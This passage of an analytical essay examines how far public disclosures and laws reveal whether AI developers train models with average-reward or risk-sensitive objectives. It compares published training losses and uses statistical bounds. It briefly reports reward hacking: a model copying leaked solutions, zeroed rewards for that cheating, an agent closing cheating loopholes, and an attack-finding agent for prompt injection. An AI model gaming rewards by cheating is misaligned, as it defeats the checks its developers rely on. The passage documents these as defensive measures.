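Every developer, open or closed, has to publish a summary of its training data. The AI Office's template covers broad kinds of data used in pretraining and post-training, such as public datasets, licensed material, web pages, user data and synthetic data. A summary could show that a company trained on conversations with its users, but it would not show whether the company used them as examples to imitate, as prompts for reinforcement learning or as ratings in a reward.

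Anthropic's training data summary for Claude Opus 5 similarly mentions preference data but not how much weight preferences had in the reward.

Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to improve scores on training data, and they matched their indicators to the template so that later editions can measure the effect. They note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from model developers. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the code of practice.

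In late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and OpenAI. xAI had signed part of it. The other five, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, had signed none of it, though the Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others, but the code appeared partway through the scoring, so it can hardly have caused the difference.

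The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2, 2026, which gives companies a stronger reason to have their documentation ready but does not make it public. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card the following month. The card omits the algorithm, reward weights and regularizer, though OpenAI may have described them in documents that the AI Office can request.

### California and New York

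Two California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of the datasets they trained on, including any used for fine-tuning. The summary must explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, which is the closest the law comes to requiring disclosure of a training objective. A developer could comply by writing that it used preference comparisons to make answers more helpful, without explaining how it turned those comparisons into a reward.

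SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not require them to disclose what post-training optimized. With each new model, a developer must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and a framework that explains how they manage such risks, though they may remove trade secrets from the framework.

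New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators later amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. The main differences are in enforcement and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

| Requirement | What comes closest to the objective | Who can see it |
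|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training methods and what the model is designed to optimize for | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU AI Act, data summary | Kinds and sources of training data | The public |
| California AB 2013 | Datasets and how they serve the system's purpose | The public |
| California SB 53 | How the developer limits catastrophic risk | The public, apart from redactions |
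| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public, apart from redactions |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to disclose a loss, a reward or its weights. The frameworks under SB 53 can provide evidence about a developer's attitude to risk, because they must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic and how it reviews its safeguards before release. For example, a developer might commit not to release any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons unless its safeguards pass a set test. Like OpenAI's alignment tests for internal use, this commitment would constrain which model the developer releases, but the framework would not have to mention the training objective.

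## How far a claim about industry practice can rest on these reports

Most items on the checklist can't be filled in from transparency scores or disclosure laws, so any claim about what frontier developers optimize depends on the documents they chose to publish. The table compares one well-documented recent model or model family from each developer. "Full" means a reader could compute the item, and "part" means the developer gives some information but not enough to compute it. For the loss, naming an algorithm counts as "part", but saying only "reinforcement learning" does not.

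| Developer and model | Loss | Reward source | Reward and task weights | Advantage normalization | Regularizer | Prompt selection | Checkpoint selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Part |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Super | Full | Part | Full | Full | Full | Part | Part |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Part | Part | – | Part | Part | Part | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Part | Part | – | Part | Part | Part | – |
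| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Part | Part | – | – | Part | Part | Part |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | Part |
| Anthropic, recent Claude Opus | – | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 | – | Part | – | – | – | – | – |

The four closed developers disclose partial information for 7 of their 28 cells and nothing for the rest. All four leave blank the columns for the loss, weights, normalization and regularizer, where a risk-sensitive term would be easiest to recognize.

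### Five more open reports

Five other developers have published a reinforcement-learning loss. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, Z.ai's *GLM-5* and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*, all from 2026, describe recent large models. MiniMax's report on M1 and Mistral's on Magistral are both from June 2025.

| Model | Advantage | Limit on change | Quantile, threshold or similar term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Reward minus group mean | Penalty on moving away from the previous policy | Percentile of answer length |
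| GLM-5 | Also divided by the standard deviation | Clipping, no KL penalty | Correctness called a prerequisite for other goals |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Reward minus group mean, then adjusted for quality | Mask on token ratios, no KL term | Quantile of answer length, zero reward for confirmed cheating |
| MiniMax-M1 | Also divided by the standard deviation | Cap on token weights, no KL penalty | None in the printed loss |
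| Magistral | Reward minus group mean, then divided by a standard deviation across the minibatch | Clipping, no KL penalty | None in the printed loss |

A search of these reports for "percentile" or "quantile" finds two matches. Both are rules about answer length, and neither gives extra weight to low rewards. Moonshot sets a token budget for each problem from a percentile of the lengths of its correct answers. In alternating phases of training, an answer that exceeds the budget earns no reward if the model already solves the problem often enough. Xiaomi deducts reward from a successful answer that is much longer than a chosen quantile of the lengths of successful answers to the same prompt.

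Kimi K2.5's penalty differs from the usual KL term, though the two are easily confused. It is $\tau$ times the squared logarithm of a token's new probability divided by its old one, so the penalty is $0.48\tau$ when the probability doubles and $1.92\tau$ when it quadruples. The old probability comes from the policy that generated the answers, which is updated every round, so the penalty slows the policy's movement without tying it to a fixed starting point. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) adds that objectives of the Kimi type are generally biased. They reach their intended optimum only if the baseline takes one particular value, which need not be the mean reward.

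GLM-5's reasoning stage comes close to the case where training maximizes an arcsine function of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. Z.ai removed the KL term, kept the division by the standard deviation and trained entirely on-policy. The match is not exact because the formula also divides by answer length.

MiMo-V2.6 has the most unusual rewards. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result (0 or 1) by a score for the solution and a score for the model's working habits. A passing answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a reward of 0.36, while one with two scores of 0.65 gets about 0.42. Both pairs average 0.65, so multiplying the scores favors balance in a way that averaging them would not. This is still less strict than Olmo 3's rule that an answer must meet every constraint.

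When an answer scores below its group's average, Xiaomi also multiplies the penalty on tokens with formatting or tool-call errors and shrinks the penalty on the other tokens to compensate. If 50 of 1,000 penalized tokens contained such errors and the multiplier were 3, the penalty on the other 950 would fall by about 11%. The extra penalty applies to malformed commands, not to harmful results.

### Three versions of the claim

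The claim that frontier developers maximize average reward and use no worst-case or risk-sensitive objective can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Version | What it is about | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some large open models trained on an averaged reward | Particular models | Showing that every apparent example is wrong |
| None of these reports states a risk-sensitive objective | Documents | One printed formula |
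| Frontier developers do not use one | Practice at every leading company | One training run, public or not |

One example is enough to support the first version of the claim, and there are several. The training objectives for Olmo 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2.6 all subtract a mean from the reward without dividing by a standard deviation, and average the result over prompts.

A formula is better evidence of what a developer ran than a description in words. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that they train teachers with GRPO "to maximize expected reward". Many researchers describe GRPO this way whether or not their version divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the same description from a developer doesn't show which version ran.

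The second version requires knowing what a risk-sensitive objective would look like in print. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one that researchers proposed in 2024:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $G$ is the score of an answer and $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers to a prompt. Nothing like this appears in any of the objectives that the ten open developers print for their released models. The idea was available to them. *RiskPO* (2025) applies risk measures to language models trained with verifiable rewards, and cites work on the same measures in reinforcement learning from a decade earlier.

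Even this textbook formula may not do what a reader expects, because it is cautious about the answers to each prompt but can give no credit for progress on the hardest prompts. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of $p$, each prompt has a value of $\max(0,\,1-(1-p)/\alpha)$. For $\alpha=0.5$, success rates of 90%, 75% and 40% give values of 0.8, 0.5 and zero, so raising a prompt's success rate from 10% to 40% would bring no benefit. A claim about risk therefore has to specify which outcomes the risk concerns.

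The second version therefore holds for the objectives printed in the reports if "risk-sensitive" means a tail average, a variance penalty or a minimum over prompts. The third version is a much stronger claim, and most of the evidence for it is missing.

### What missing data allow

Suppose that 5 of 13 developers disclose their objectives and all 5 train without a risk-sensitive term. These numbers are illustrative. If the other 8 do the same, the practice is universal. If none of them does, its prevalence is 5 in 13, or 38%. In general, if $k$ of the $n$ developers that disclose have a trait, its share among all $N$ developers lies between

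$$\frac{k}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+(N-n)}{N}.$$

Economists call these Manski bounds. They require no assumptions about the developers that did not disclose their practice, and only further disclosure can narrow them. Learning one more developer's practice would move one end of the range by about 8 percentage points.

Statistical sampling gives tighter limits, but only if the developers who disclosed are a random sample. Suppose someone draws 8 developers at random from a large population and finds no risk-sensitive objective. If a share $q$ of the population used one, the chance of missing it in all 8 draws would be $(1-q)^8$. That chance is 5% when $q$ is 31%, so at 95% confidence nearly a third of developers could still use such an objective. Ten draws, the number of open developers in the two tables, would lower the limit only to 26%, and it would take 59 draws to lower it to 5%.

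There are few frontier developers, which makes the sample slightly more informative. If there were only 13 and the 8 were chosen at random, the chance of a sample with no users of a risk-sensitive objective would be 13% if two of the 13 used one, and 3.5% if three did. The 95% upper limit would then be two developers, or 15%. Without random selection, all five developers outside the sample could be users, or 38% of the 13.

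Both calculations assume that the 8 developers don't use a risk-sensitive objective, but the evidence for this is usually only that their documents don't mention one.

### How much silence is worth

Silence is evidence of absence only to the extent that the developer would have mentioned the practice. Let $u$ be the probability, before reading anything, that a developer uses a risk-sensitive objective, and $d$ the chance that its document would reveal this if it were true. After a silent document, the probability becomes

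$$\frac{u(1-d)}{1-ud}.$$

The table starts from $u=20\%$. All the values of $d$ are invented to show how much depends on the kind of document.

| Document that mentions no risk-sensitive term | Chance it would have revealed one | Probability of use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full training code and configuration | 95% | 1.2% |
| Technical report with a printed loss | 70% | 7.0% |
| System card with one page on training | 5% | 19.2% |

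A full code release shows almost conclusively whether a developer used a risk-sensitive objective, but a system card provides little evidence. This weakens the third version of the claim most, because that version requires that no closed developer used one. If four of them each had an independent 20% chance of using one, the chance that none did would be 41%. Four system cards that don't mention such an objective would raise it only to 43%.

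A technical report is also less revealing than it may seem, because the change can be very small. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the mean-centered advantage with

$$A_\beta(y)=\frac1\beta\left(\frac{e^{\beta r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[e^{\beta r(y')}\big]}-1\right)$$

and describes this as a drop-in replacement that needs only minimal changes to GRPO code. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary mean-centering. A positive $\beta$ makes training risk-seeking, which the paper uses to encourage exploration, and a negative one makes it risk-averse.

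| | Correct answer, 1 of 8 correct | Wrong answer, 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centered | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| $\beta=2$ (risk-seeking) | 1.55 | −0.42 |
| $\beta=-2$ (risk-averse) | 0.42 | −1.55 |

A developer could change GRPO and still write "we use GRPO" and list its rewards accurately. DeepSeek's unannounced change to GRPO in V3.2 shows how easily this can happen.

Researchers are also more likely to disclose some parts of a training objective than others. They have a reason to publish a new loss, since other people may adopt and cite it. Few would think to report that a grader gives zero for one type of mistake, although that can make training just as cautious. A report that mentions neither tail averages nor thresholds inside the reward is therefore stronger evidence against the use of tail averages than against the use of thresholds.

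MiMo-V2.6 is an open release that falls between the categories. Xiaomi published its training framework, a set of environments and a 9-billion-parameter model on which others can try them. During the large run, it also widened some limits on token ratios and narrowed others according to the policy's entropy. The framework shows what the software can do, but only the log of that run would show which limits applied at each step.

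### Why the reports are not independent draws

Developers copy one another, so their reports are not fully independent evidence of industry practice. NVIDIA, Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Mistral all built on DeepSeek's GRPO, and several also adopted DAPO's prompt filtering. None of their formulas has a tail average, partly because GRPO never had one.

Distillation from several specialist teachers spread even faster. Xiaomi presented it as a new post-training paradigm in January 2026, in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Zhang finds related designs in DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. In August, Motif Technologies used this kind of distillation to merge six teachers trained with GRPO and one trained with SFT (*Motif 3*, 2026). *Micius-Flash* (2026) described using it with four teachers in November.

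Moonshot AI may have made the same change. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (July 2026) highlights reinforcement learning, but an outside reader's notes on the release describe nine reinforcement-learning experts merged by multi-teacher distillation. If the notes are right, Kimi K2.5's formula no longer described Moonshot's flagship model within six months.

The copies differ in their details. DeepSeek minimizes the reverse KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. *Micius-Flash* uses the forward KL with the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into one category. MiMo-V2.5 adds an outcome reward to the teacher's signal, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), so its student can be rewarded for doing better than its teacher. These differences affect what the student learns, but none adds a worst-case term.

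A rough correction for this dependence divides the number of reports by $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between recipes. With a correlation of 0.25, also an invented figure, eight reports count as about three independent ones. If none of three independent reports shows a practice, up to 63% of developers could still use it, compared with 31% if there were eight.

Models also depend on each other through their data. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on answers from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. For GLM-5, Z.ai selected mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. The results from two closed models thus helped determine which prompts counted in an open model's average, and problems that none of the models could solve were left out.

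Published recipes overrepresent methods that worked. A team that tried a worst-case objective and abandoned it would often omit the attempt from its report. Such failures would support the claim about current practice, but they would also show that developers had considered the alternative, and readers can't count them. Conversely, a company that competes on reliability might withhold a method because it worked unusually well.

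The most serious problem is that most of the developers who disclose their training methods are not the ones the claim is about. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That lag is short for capability but not for training recipes, since DeepSeek replaced the last stage of its pipeline in less than five months.

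The gap also varies by subject. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its largest open model beat a version of GPT-5.6 on a test of long tasks with many tools, while closed models remained well ahead in expert-level science. If closed developers have a training method that open ones lack, its effects are more likely to show in science than in tool use. However, larger models or better data could produce the same gap.

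### From open models to closed ones

Since direct evidence about closed developers is so thin, people often argue from the open models instead.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and described its training only as large-scale reinforcement learning. A few months later DeepSeek published R1, which also reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

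R1 shows that simple rewards for correct answers are sufficient to produce this kind of reasoning, but not that OpenAI used only those rewards. A developer that added a penalty for rare, serious errors would probably also get a model that reasons at length and does well on AIME, so the resemblance hardly favors one explanation over the other. If such reasoning were certain under an average-case objective and 90% likely under a risk-sensitive one, observing it would lower the probability of a risk-sensitive objective only slightly, for example from 20% to 18%. Chen's remark is stronger evidence because he knew both recipes, but it covers only "some of the core ideas."

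R1 was also not a fully independent replication. DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised paper that the web pages used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of the resemblance may have come from that data.

A second argument for generalizing across developers is that they share methods and staff. OpenAI researchers developed PPO and much of RLHF, and several of them later founded Anthropic. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, co-founded OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024 before leaving for another company. These companies' ideas about post-training are therefore probably related. But shared knowledge also lets each company choose from the whole range of methods, including the risk-sensitive ones. It supports a guess about where developers started, but is much weaker evidence about a term that one of them recently added to its objective.

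A third approach is to infer the objective from how the model behaves. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training GLM 4.6 on rewards from expert-written rubrics raised the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts from 9.3% to 17.6%. Those scores alone don't show that the developer optimized for reliability. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a rise in the success rate per attempt from 45% to 56% would produce the same improvement. The average and the worst of three attempts usually rise together, so a higher worst-of-three score is weak evidence that training targeted it.

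More testing would not remove the ambiguity. Take any policy $\pi$ and any reference model that gives some probability to each of the policy's answers, and define a reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The formula behind DPO implies that every model, including one trained on a pure worst-case objective, behaves as if its developer had maximized the average of some reward minus a KL penalty. An outsider who knows the true reward can test for risk aversion, but closed developers publish neither the reward nor the reference model.

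Studying a distilled copy of a closed model does not help much either. Wang, Zhou and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B on narrow sets of mathematics problems. The student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on easier benchmarks that resembled the training problems. On harder competition problems, it scored 3.7% lower than before distillation, even though the teacher was better at those too. A student trained on a closed model's answers could likewise match that model on familiar tests but lack whatever made it dependable elsewhere.

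### What counts as robust

Even if a developer published all its code, people could disagree about whether it used a worst-case objective, because three common practices are borderline cases.

The KL penalty looks like the least promising candidate, but it is a worst-case term in a precise sense. Imagine an adversary who lowers the reward of each answer by an amount $\Delta(y)$, which may be negative, subject to a limit on the total distortion as measured on the reference model. Then

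$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\Delta]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le1 .$$

The adversary does best with $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the reward most for answers that training has made much more likely. For example, suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, the trained policy writes the first 90% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The adversary lowers the first answer's reward by 0.59 and raises the second's by 1.61. This reduces the policy's average reward by 0.37, which equals the KL divergence.

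A KL penalty therefore protects against a faulty reward, but not against bad outcomes that the reward scores correctly, because the penalty doesn't depend on how much rewards vary. If protecting against a faulty reward is enough to make an objective worst-case, OpenAI has used one since InstructGPT, and so did Meta for Llama 2 and DeepSeek for R1. By that standard, Olmo 3, GLM-5, MiniMax-M1 and Magistral are less robust than those older models, since their developers removed the penalty.

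Prompt reweighting comes closer to the usual meaning of risk aversion. If a developer uses mean-centered rewards and samples each prompt in proportion to its failure rate, $1-p$, the update follows $(1-p)\nabla p$, which is the gradient of $p-\tfrac12p^2$. That curve flattens as $p$ rises, so two prompts each solved 30% of the time score higher (0.255 on average) than one solved 10% of the time and another solved 50% of the time (0.235). Moonshot described this kind of sampling for Kimi 1.5 as a way to focus effort where the model was weak, and the loss it published was still an average.

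*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) suggests a cleaner test, which is whether the objective is linear in the policy. Average reward passes, because choosing between two policies by coin flip gives the average of their two rewards. Tail averages and similar risk measures fail. Applied strictly, however, the test also rules out the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. By that standard, many of these open reports state an objective other than a plain average, most of them for reasons unrelated to caution.

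Neither the loss nor the test of linearity reveals safety thresholds, because they act inside the reward. Llama 2's threshold is the clearest example. Xiaomi sets the reward to zero when its grader confirms that MiMo-V2.6 copied a leaked solution. Z.ai describes correctness as "a prerequisite for all subsequent optimization" in GLM-5's general training, which might mean a threshold or only a priority in reward design.

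| If "worst-case or risk-sensitive" includes | Do these documents contain an example? | Claim about frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Only tail averages, variance penalties or a minimum over prompts | No | Unrefuted but weakly supported |
| Prompt reweighting towards failures | Yes, Kimi 1.5 | Depends on whether Moonshot counts as frontier |
| Safety thresholds in the reward | Yes, Llama 2 | False for Meta in 2023 |
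| KL penalties | Yes, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and R1 | False |

The same question applies to searches for failures outside the reward. Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi had a separate agent look for ways to cheat in each coding environment, closed the loopholes it found, and repeated this until the agent could not cheat in any of them. Xiaomi therefore held the environments to a worst-case standard before training, although the training run itself maximized an average. If OpenAI's attack-finding agent, GPT-Red, kept adapting while GPT-6 Astra trained, OpenAI used something close to a worst-case objective for prompt injection, and the third version of the claim is false even on a fairly narrow reading.
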